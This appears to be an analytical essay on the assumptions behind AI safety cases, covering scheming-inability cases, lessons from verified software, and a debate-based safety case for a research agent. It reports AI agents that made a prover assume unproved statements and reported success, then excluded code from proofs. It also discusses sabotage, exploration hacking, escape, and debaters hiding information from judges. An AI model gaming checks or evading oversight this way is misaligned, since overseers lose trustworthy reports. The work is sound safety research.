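| Deficit 1: the safety case may cite a different version | Unlikely. An engineer compared the two statements line by line. **Accepted** |
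| Reasons to think the theorem applies | The hospital picks changes at random, blocks any sabotage it finds and can switch the agent off |
| Deficit 2: the agent may predict which changes will escape inspection | This would void the bound. The old software chose by serial number, which the agent could see. Engineers changed the design, and a separate server now makes a random choice after the agent submits. **Accepted** |
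| Deficit 3: reviewers may miss sabotage | In a trial they recognised 32 of 40 planted changes (80%), which raises the bound to 0.32. Next step: give each inspected change two reviewers and repeat the trial. **Not acceptable** |
| Deficit 4: real sabotage may be subtler than the planted changes | No evidence either way. Next step: have a copy of the agent write the changes for the next trial. **Open** |
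| Deficit 5: managers may take sabotage for an honest mistake and leave the agent running | Each extra chance adds as much again to the bound. New operating rule: the agent stays off until an outside investigator reports. **Accepted** |
| Raised by | Proof engineer (1), pharmacy safety lead (2 and 5), outside reviewer (3 and 4) |
| Reopen if | The model, the selection software or the review team changes |
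| Overall status | **Open.** The hospital can't rely on the claim yet |

Deficits 2 to 5 are gaps in knowledge about bridging assumptions. Deficit 3 has become something worse, because the trial produced counter-evidence.

The planned repair also adds the assumption that two reviewers miss sabotage independently. If they do, and each misses it 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time, and the bound falls to just under 0.1. But a change subtle enough to fool one reviewer is more likely than average to fool another, so the entry also needs a row for the independence assumption.

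By the three-over-*n* rule of thumb, the next trial would need about 70 planted changes, and the reviewers would have to recognise all of them. That is a realistic number, unlike the three billion decisions in the file-server example. However, a pair who really recognise 96% of changes would miss about three in 70 on average, so they would usually fail. The hospital would do better to inspect every change, because then the reviewers would need to recognise only 91%.

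A completed form can still contain poor reasoning. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone that alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it because its sensors disagree. Their completed card mentions radar clutter as a possible cause, but the proposed fix, to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, does nothing about radar clutter. The card does at least make the mismatch easy to spot.

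They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people make a safety case look robust by recording trivial doubts and leaving out serious ones. A long entry about word processors could have this effect. Gohar and colleagues describe only two case studies in detail and leave user studies for later, so it isn't known whether people in ordinary projects would use the cards honestly, or at all.

### A critique of alignment safety cases

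Feakins and colleagues think the people who write safety cases for frontier AI mostly don't use methods like this. Their paper, which appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026, begins with the reason alignment researchers give for using safety cases, which is that industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them. The less the methods resemble each other, the less those industries' experience tells us about safety cases for AI, even if the name is the same.

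The main complaint is that alignment researchers tend to write a safety case for a finished model at deployment, and to argue from tests that found nothing seriously wrong. Safety engineers work on theirs from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where systems are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

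This objection matters for chains that begin with a theorem. These chains assume that training brings the system to the state the theorem describes before deployment, and that the property persists after deployment. Tests on release day are weak evidence for either assumption.

Their criticism of how researchers draw the arguments is less convincing. They object that a template for showing that a model can't help with cyberattacks puts evidence directly under a claim, with no argument in between. But Rushby found the same omission in an example from the GSN community's own standard, and noted that CAE permits it, though its guidance discourages it. He disapproved of the practice, but the alignment researchers seem to have copied it from safety engineers.

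Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards from the start, remove those they can, and make the rest less likely or less severe. Developers should keep a hazard log, and a named "risk owner" should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In one of their examples, a model learns about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons partly from training data too large to clean completely. The developers therefore train the model on human feedback, then train it further to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and the risk owner may have to accept that side effect too.

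They then draw a GSN diagram for two dangers, weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims). The diagram uses assurance claim points and covers controls for each danger during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research, including the sketch of a safety case built on debate. This is fine as an illustration, but a confidence argument for a real model would have to explain why research on other systems, or on a hypothetical one, is appropriate evidence. Feakins and colleagues don't expect much help from proofs either, because they think formal methods will probably struggle with large general-purpose neural networks.

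As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct reply. OpenAI's September guidelines are consistent with the complaint about timing, though the paper may not have influenced them. They call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that anyone who applies standard safety engineering to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. If he is right, safety engineers could record the deficits in an alignment argument well and still have no way to reduce them. Long is a PhD student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, where Feakins and colleagues also work.

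There is independent evidence that published cases leave deficits unresolved. Barrett, Bloomfield and four co-authors spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a Google DeepMind safety case, and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so.

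The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth and found some. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, the damage came from ordinary access and a failure of ordinary controls.

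DeepMind published a list of defeaters for its own argument, which is more than most developers do. It stated that the case would hold in the near future despite these defeaters, but it didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers judged the case by the stricter standard for deployment, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on it when deploying the model or had written it only as research.

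## Where proofs about real software and protocols have failed

Safety cases for frontier AI are too new for anyone to know which of their assumptions usually fail, but software verification has a longer record. Computer scientists have proved properties of operating systems, encryption libraries and network protocols that people use, and some of those systems failed anyway. For each failure, we can ask whether the proof or a bridging assumption was wrong.

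These proofs typically show that a program meets its specification, which is an exact description of what it must do. A computer usually checks every step. Someone still has to assume that the specification describes what users want, and that the compiler, the other software and the chip behave as expected.

### The seL4 kernel and its list of assumptions

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and stops other programs from interfering with each other. seL4 is a kernel small enough to prove things about. Klein (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that its C code does what the specification requires. Later proofs cover security properties, such as one program being unable to learn another's secrets without permission.

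The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions in plain language.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM chips, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | The chip works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles the chip's caches correctly, and this has no other effect on its behaviour |
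| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a consistent starting state |
| Virtual memory | The developers found every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs |
| Direct memory access | No device overwrites the kernel's memory without going through the processor |
| Side channels | The model of the hardware includes every route by which information could leak |

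Most of these are specific enough to act on. An engineer can read 340 lines of assembly, and the developers have reviewed such parts by hand. The entry on virtual memory has the same weakness as the insulin pump's hazard log. The developers proved that the kernel meets every condition they thought of, but they couldn't use the prover to check whether they had missed one.

When the company Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips in 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced the result with a link to the list of assumptions in the same sentence. The last assumption on the list is that the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The Foundation knows this is false, because programs can leak information through timing, which the model omits. It therefore claims only that secrets don't leak through the channels in the model. Anyone who finds a false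 assumption in an alignment chain could likewise narrow the claim until it no longer needs that assumption.

The list has also changed since 2009, when it included the compiler, the program that turns C code into instructions for the chip. Heiser (2026) considers this a real worry because the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably has bugs, and because the rules of C are ambiguous, so the compiler could interpret a line differently from the people who wrote the proof. On some chips, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, so the developers no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the tool, parts of which give less assurance than the main prover.

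The Foundation also assumes that the underlying logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly, but it keeps these two assumptions off the main list. It advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other seven instead, though the people who maintain a kernel aren't the most neutral judges of its proof. The Foundation's maintenance work fits this advice. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) "focusses on validating assumptions" and fixes a possible crash in cache maintenance on older Arm chips, which appears to belong under hardware management.

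### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Outside researchers provide a better test. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers. The computers stay in agreement by following a set of rules called a protocol, which is notoriously hard for programmers to implement.

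The team read the code and specifications, listed the assumptions the developers seemed to be making, and tried to violate each one. They built a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted writes to disk and returned spurious errors. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from similar unverified systems, existed in the others. They found 16 bugs, and the developers confirmed or fixed nearly all of them.

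| Where the bugs were | Number | The assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Code for communication | 5 | Messages arrive once and in one piece, and clients send only well-behaved input |
| Code for disk operations | 3 | A disk operation finishes completely or not at all, even in a crash |
| Limits on resources | 3 | Packets, buffers and memory are always big enough |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification covers what users rely on |
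| Verification tools | 3 | The prover runs, and the tools around it report its verdict correctly |

The first three groups belong to what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those two steps lost the data. In another case, code that came directly from verified code crashed because it ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the rest. The proof didn't cover memory use.

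The specification bugs did no harm by themselves, but they would have let harmful code pass verification. IronFleet detected repeated requests and carried out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and didn't consider it a bug. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear, which amounts to writing out a bridging assumption after Fonseca and colleagues had reported the gap.

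IronFleet's build tool declared a program verified even though the prover had crashed. Someone had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, which caused the crash. The build tool read a message reporting no errors and stopped before the next message, which reported the crash. In this state it would pass any program.

None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs specifically. Such bugs are not rare in unverified systems. The team found 12 in a year's worth of bug reports from four of these systems, with at least one in each. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a verified part fails only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it, while a single mistake is enough in the shim layer.

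The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. The search also focused on source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the proofs prevented bugs in the code they covered and that the problems arose at the edges of that code, which were typically a few hundred lines in systems of 20,000 to 54,000.

### A Wi-Fi protocol with a correct proof

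Most Wi-Fi networks have long relied on a security protocol called WPA2. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange a few messages, known as the handshake, to agree on a secret key. They then encrypt their data with the key and a counter that goes up with every message.

In 2005 researchers published a proof that the handshake gives the two devices a key that nobody else knows. Cryptographers had also proved that the encryption is secure, provided that nobody uses the same key with the same counter value twice. The security of the whole thing therefore needed a bridging assumption:

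(handshake theorem and encryption theorem and "no counter value ever repeats under the same key") ⇒ the data stays secret

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make this assumption false. Installing a key for encryption resets the counter, and nothing in the standard stopped a device from installing the same key again. The 2005 proof was about who knows the key, and its model left out when a device installs it, so the theorem was still true even though the protocol was broken. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) attributes the failure to people studying the handshake and the encryption separately, with apparently nobody looking closely at the two together.

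Writing out the chain should have exposed the gap. The encryption theorem explicitly assumes the condition about the counter, and the handshake theorem doesn't establish it, so someone working from both theorems would have had to ask what does. Answering that would have been harder, because the standard runs to more than 3,000 pages and gave no formal description of the states that a device passes through during the handshake. Vanhoef noticed the problem while rereading code for a different paper.

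The first repairs also had flaws. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed fixes and argued informally that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the same two researchers bypassed both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show the 2017 flaw. It included features that look irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode. Their model reproduced the known attacks when the fixes were left out, and they proved that the keys stay secret once certain fixes are included.

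Their check on the model, whether it can reproduce a well-known failure, is worth reusing. If it can't, a proof in that model is weak evidence about failures of the same kind.

### Recent failures, some in software that AI wrote

Later failures have mostly been similar, but some were in the specifications and proofs themselves. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging system Signal. The other four were in verified specifications and proof code. They include a wrong constant, a wrong specification of multiplication that undermined other proofs, and a false proof about how the software packs data into bytes.

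Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (February 2026) that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He works at Cryspen, which makes the library. Kobeissi kept revising his paper until June, so the post can't count as an answer to his final list. For HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use, Bhargavan reports two specification errors in nine years. Bugs were more common in its unverified connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines beside 135,000 lines of generated code. The fault therefore usually seems to lie outside the proof, though "it's never the proof" is too strong.

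AI agents now write verified software too, and here the verified parts have held up well. Ten agents built lean-zip, a compression program, and proved in the proof checker Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how another agent tested lean-zip on malformed files. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

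Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write a collection of security software. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check, but one program for secure connections still used two items in the wrong order when computing its encryption keys. The specification didn't include the order, so no proof covered it, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to communicate with an independent one.

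Philipp also saw a failure that the older studies don't describe. When an agent couldn't prove certain statements, it instructed the prover to assume them and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this and banned it, and the agent then began excluding pieces of code from the proof. An empty specification would also let an agent report success. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), the verifier accepts a specification that requires nothing of a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters.

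A related trick can fool people who trust a proof checker's approval. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a short bogus proof that Lean had accepted. One function gave one answer in Lean's logic and another as compiled code, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The proof relied on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, not on a fault in Lean's core. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so the hospital's entry for its inspection theorem should record them along with Lean's acceptance.

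Two checkers will agree on the wrong answer if they follow the same faulty specification, a problem the hospital's two reviewers also had. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built two verified checkers for each format so that a mistake in one would show up as a disagreement. This would not reveal faults in a shared specification, and the project's reviews did find such faults, including in published standards.

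### What carries over to alignment

If an alignment theorem has a machine-checked proof, the proof is probably the least likely place for an error. Many theorems in the field have only a proof on paper, and most of the evidence above has little bearing on those. The 2005 Wi-Fi result is a partial exception, because its published proofs were sketches and the failure was not in them.

Some of the methods carry over as well. Fonseca and colleagues found IronFleet's missing requirement by breaking the program on purpose and seeing that it still passed verification. Someone with a chain of bridging assumptions can do the same on paper. In the file-server example, they would replace the careful administrators with reckless ones and check which row of the table becomes false. If none does, the table is missing an assumption. Writing specifications can also be useful even when the proofs find nothing.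 *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no new memory vulnerabilities, but the work exposed missing and incorrect safety notes that programmers rely on. This gives some support to the view, which Graydon doubted, that formalising an argument reveals what it depends on.

The reassuring part of this record applies much less well to alignment theorems. Fonseca and colleagues could state each failed assumption precisely enough to test it, and their tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. An engineer can easily test the assumption that the network never delivers a packet twice by delivering one twice, but there is no comparable test for the assumption that the imitation model matches the administrators in every situation the system reaches. The verified systems also had exact specifications, which nobody has for harm, and even experts with such a specification in front of them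 disagreed about whether it should cover repeated requests.

The proof also covers a much smaller share of the file-server system than of seL4. In seL4 it covers most of the kernel, and the assumptions about code are limited to an identifiable remainder of about 1,500 lines. In the file-server system the theorem covers only the few lines that pick a suggestion, not the trained model that supplies the suggestions. Almost the whole system is shim layer, the kind of code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

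## From a theorem about debate to a claim about a deployed research agent

In May 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). It writes out a chain for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The chain includes a place for a theorem about a debate protocol. That theorem was not published until a month later, so we can compare what it proves with what the safety case needed.

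### How two debaters can help one judge

Developers often train a model by rewarding its good answers, which stops working once nobody can tell which answers are good. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate to address this problem. One AI system answers a question, another attacks the answer, and a human judge decides who won. Developers train both systems to win. Even if the judge can't check the whole answer, they may be able to check the one small point on which the debaters end up disagreeing.

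*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI programmer that submits a large change to some software. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces through the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step, which calls a library, claiming that the library doesn't behave as the programmer says. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company's servers run a different version. To settle this, the judge only has to look up a version number.

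In theory, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) covers any calculation that a circuit of *m* logic gates can perform. One debater writes down the output of every gate, the other points to a gate that is wrong, and the judge checks that gate. The judge reads at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent always finds a wrong gate if there is one.

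### When both debaters know that the answer is wrong

Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ten contains a factor. Her opponent Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. He picks a range at random, Alice divides it into ten again, and so on. After about 300 rounds they reach a single number. Bob's chance of having picked the right range every time is practically zero, so he almost certainly loses, even though both debaters know that Alice is lying.

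This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that it contains a flaw neither side can find with its computing power. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. One way to avoid it is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a human could judge, but then the debate loses most of its efficiency.

Prover-estimator debate is a different remedy. Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

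1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim.
5. When the claims are small enough, a human judges the last one. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she got its direction right, and loses that amount if she got it wrong.

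In the example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't tell them apart either, so she picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a human could check the claim at once, she would gain 0.1 the nine times out of ten it is true and lose 0.9 the one time it is false. On average she would gain nothing, so the obfuscation would no longer help her.

Bob could also abuse these rules. If the number is prime, a dishonest Bob can insist that it isn't and spread his error evenly over the ten ranges. He is then completely wrong about the question but only 10% wrong about each range, and after another round he is only 1% wrong about each smaller range. The protocol counters this by giving Alice points whenever she spots a mismatch between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for the subclaims beneath it, with more points at stake in each later round.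 This works only if errors can't shrink too fast from one round to the next.

### Stability and the rest of the theorem

Stability limits how fast errors can shrink. A breakdown is *s*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *e*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *s* × *e*, however the errors are correlated. (The paper writes ρ for *s*, but ρ means something else in the safety case.) Alice's ten ranges have *s* = 10, because a single false claim is enough to make the conclusion wrong.

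Arguments from many pieces of evidence can have a smaller *s*. Suppose six of nine studies favour a drug, and the conclusion is that most studies favour it. The conclusion is false only if at least two of the six are wrong. If exactly two are wrong each time, spread evenly over the six, each study is wrong a third of the time but the conclusion is wrong every time, so *s* = 3. With only five favourable studies, *s* would be 5. A deductive safety-case argument that needs all ten of its premises has *s* = 10, which makes prover-estimator debate a poor way to check it.

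The theorem has five main hypotheses:

- **Checkable answers.** The question has a yes or no answer, and whichever is correct has a proof that someone could check in a reasonable number of steps by consulting human judgement.
- **Breakdown.** The check splits into *q* subclaims at a time over *d* rounds, and ends in questions for humans. What humans say about those questions counts as correct.
- **Provability.** Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up.
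- **Stability.** Every step of the breakdown is *s*-stable.
- **Equilibrium.** Alice's strategy does nearly as well as any could against a Bob who adapts to it nearly as well as possible. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds.

Choose a small number ε. If provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/*s*^(*d*+1) of questions, and the players are within that same margin of an exact equilibrium, then

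probability that Alice's answer is correct > 1 − 5ε

With the drug example's *s* = 3 and five rounds, *s*^(*d*+1) is 729. To guarantee 95% correct answers, ε must be 1%, so stability and provability may each fail on at most one question in 72,900. By the three-over-*n* rule of thumb, a developer would need about 219,000 test questions with no failures to support each condition. Bob may also need a lot of computing power. Leaving out an unstated constant, the paper's bound on the size of his circuit is about 10²⁰ gates per bit of the question when *q* = 9. A trained network might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

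Without stability, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't get the full reward. If both players are honest, Alice earns a small payoff (1/729 in this example) for agreeing with Bob at the start. If Alice lies often, a Bob as good as the theorem requires can keep her payoff below that amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. In principle, a developer could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, but would need confidence in Bob and a great many debates to measure such a small payoff.

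Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the first version in June 2025, and its main theorem was wrong. They had defined stability using conditional probabilities, but the proof requires a bound on the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision. Any safety case that cited the theorem in the meantime would have contained a false premise. Machine-checked software proofs have a better record, and a complete machine-checked proof would probably have exposed this mistake.

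### A simpler protocol with the same limit

The three researchers who repaired the theorem have since helped design a replacement for the protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a game in which Bob gives no probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Bob calculates how stable the argument is, assuming her answers are correct, and if it is too fragile, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with the most important ones most likely to be chosen, and the debate continues there.

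In the drug example, he would pick one of the six studies that Alice called favourable. If her conclusion is false, at least two of the six must be false too, so he has at least a 1/3 chance of picking a false one. Over five rounds, a lie therefore has at least a 1/3⁵ chance, or one in 243, of reaching the human judge. Running about 1,120 debates on the same question would catch the lie 99% of the time. Checking the whole argument would mean asking humans 59,049 questions.

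This is a clear improvement. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held on average. Honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument and solve a standard optimisation problem, so he needs far fewer than 10²⁰ gates. However, Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim, and her argument must still be stable. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers, which is the only known way to use it.

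### The safety case for a research agent

The agent in the safety case works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing a week or two of human labour, and returns something like a research paper. The developers reset the datacentre after each run. A second copy of the model gives staff advice but can't run code. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

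The company trains the agent by debate and continues this training after deployment. Debaters argue about each of the agent's actions, and the company retrains the model at regular intervals. When the agent finishes a paper, a version of the model with extra training as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses it only if it passes every time.

The argument that the agent won't cause unacceptable outcomes has four key claims:

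1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate doesn't drift above a set limit in use.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

Nobody can test the second claim by marking the agent's answers, because the company needs debate for the questions where it can't mark them. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure called M, which works through every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of each branch. M would take far too long to run. They argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and separately that M's answers are true.

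The text of the sketch contains 17 leaf claims beneath the four key claims, though the number depends on how they are counted. In the table, "conjectured" means the sketch gives reasons or expert judgement but no proof or data that would settle the claim, and "planned" means it describes evidence that has yet to be obtained. "Theorem" marks a claim that the mathematics itself should prove. The other kinds are the headings used earlier for bridging assumptions.

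| Leaf claim | Kind | Evidence offered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | | | |
| C3.1: some pair of models reaches the equilibrium, and Bob needs only polynomially more computing than Alice | Theorem | A proof, then unpublished | Proved |
| C3.2: training has settled at a local equilibrium | Training | Shrinking gains from training, outputs that look reasonable | Empirical (planned) |
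| C4.1: realistic training can find the global equilibrium | Training | A result about much simpler games | Conjectured |
| C4.2: the main thing that could prevent this is exploration hacking | Dangers | None | Blank |
| C4.3: exploration hacking hasn't happened | Training | "Exploration guarantees", which nobody can yet give | Conjectured |
| **Few errors** | | | |
| C3.4: at equilibrium, debate gives nearly the same answers as M | Theorem | A proof, then unpublished | Proved, if the hypotheses hold |
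| C4.4: the structure of M leads to the truth | Meaning | Theoretical arguments | Conjectured |
| C5.1: human judges have limited systematic error | Meaning | Trial debates | Empirical (planned) |
| C5.2: the AI model that stands in for human judges has limited systematic error | Hypotheses | Tests showing that it is unable to scheme | Empirical (planned) |
| C4.6: small disturbances don't change M's answers (stability) | Hypotheses | None | Blank |
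| C4X.1: nothing else makes M wrong | Dangers | Red-teaming | Empirical (planned) |
| **No drift** | | | |
| C2.3: the error rate stays within the limit in use | Persistence | Continued training, correctly set up | Empirical (planned) |
| **Tolerance** | | | |
| C2X.1: sabotage, malicious code and escape are the only threats | Dangers | Threat modelling with experts | Conjectured |
| C3.6: sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Constants | Threat modelling | Conjectured |
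| C3.7: the agent can't take Z bad actions in one run | Constants | Arithmetic from the error rate | Calculated |
| C2.5: the agent can't do unacceptable harm with malicious code | Constants | None; the sketch omits this branch | Blank |
| C2.6: the agent can't escape from the datacentre | Constants | None; the sketch omits this branch | Blank |

The table leaves out two preliminary claims: that the advice-giving copy is safe, and that the two copies together are no more dangerous than either one alone. Each would need its own argument.

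Buhl and colleagues deliberately left two evidence boxes blank. Box E5.2 is for evidence that exploration hacking is the main threat to reaching equilibrium, a claim they call "mostly a hunch". In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Box E5.5 is for evidence of stability, which they didn't yet know how to provide.

The published theorem filled neither of these boxes. It supplied the two proofs that the authors had been expecting, for C3.1 and C3.4, but these prove less than the wording of the claims suggests. The proof of C3.1 shows that a good enough Bob exists by describing how to construct him, but every step needs the correct answers, so nobody can carry out the construction. A developer could build the Bob in the October protocol, but would have to rewrite parts of the case to use that protocol. The proof of C3.4 assumes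 stability and provability, so it depends on one of the blank boxes. The theorem defined stability exactly but gave no evidence that research questions have it.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could currently make a strong case along these lines. They wrote the sketch partly to find out what was missing, and the institute based the alignment part of its research agenda on those gaps.

### What a low-stakes setting is

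Debate training leaves some errors, so the case works only in a low-stakes setting, one where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. The sketch borrows this idea from Christiano, along with a bound on the total loss. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next, and T the total number of decisions. If the training signal is perfect, the agent's total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of the order of

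ρ × k × √T

The square root is there because training keeps correcting the agent, so the average loss per decision falls as time goes on.

Suppose that a bad decision wastes at most £100 of research, that the company retrains after every 10 decisions, and that the agent makes 10,000 decisions. Taking the unstated constant in the bound as 1, the loss is at most 100 × 10 × 100 = £100,000. The worst case, in which every decision wastes £100, is £1 million. After a million decisions, the bound is £1 million and the worst case is £100 million.

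A realistic training signal is imperfect. If the agent still errs 5% of the time at equilibrium, the bound gets a second term, ρ × 5% × T, which adds £50,000 after 10,000 decisions and £5 million after a million. Beyond 40,000 decisions, the errors that training never removes add more to the bound than the ones it is still correcting.

If one decision could cost £1 billion, the bound after 10,000 decisions would be £1 trillion, which is too large to be useful. In a high-stakes setting, the claim about tolerance fails by definition. The claim about drift also fails, because a model that behaved well only during training could cause a disaster before it was retrained. The claims about equilibrium and errors could still hold. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend them, for example by having the agent propose many actions and holding a debate about each one before it acts, but they say they are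 far from confident that this would work.

Even in a low-stakes setting, the arithmetic for C3.7 is less reliable than it looks. If a run has 1,000 actions and the error rate is 1%, the agent makes ten errors per run on average. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, a run will practically never contain that many. But an agent that behaved perfectly in four runs out of five and took 50 bad actions in the fifth would also have an error rate of 1%. Without some assumption about how errors cluster, the average shows only that sabotage happens in at most a fifth of runs. The safety case lists coordination between runs as a possible defeater, but concentrating errors in a single run would be enough for sabotage.

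It is also unclear what should count as an error. A paper can mislead its readers without containing a false sentence, and Buhl and colleagues admit that their checker might miss this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a mathematical example. In an older debate protocol, one debater has to report a long series of probabilities, and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies. The debater can tilt each report slightly to convey something unrelated to the question without hurting its chance of winning, and the amount conveyed adds up over the rounds. An extra check for persistent tilts limits this but gives the judge more work. The example shows that a debater can win honestly while pursuing a second aim. It doesn't show that anyone would be misled, because it measures information in the transcript whether or not the judge notices it.

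### What if the judges are wrong?

The theorem assumes that human answers to the final questions are correct. Irving has pointed out that if people are systematically biased, even the full procedure M will give wrong answers, so the safety case fails regardless of how well debate works.

Random mistakes matter much less than systematic ones. Take the October protocol with five rounds and *s* = 3, and suppose the judge gets 1% of final questions wrong at random. An honest Alice then loses 1% of debates and a dishonest one loses at least 1.4%, so Alice still does better by being honest. Now suppose the judge also always accepts one kind of false claim. If a dishonest Alice can make all her false subclaims of that kind, she loses slightly less than 1% of debates, so training would reward her for lying.

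Later work confirms that this problem is serious. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes, but voting can make things worse if they share a bias. In his own reply, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving also looks for changes to the protocol and promises only a partial fix.

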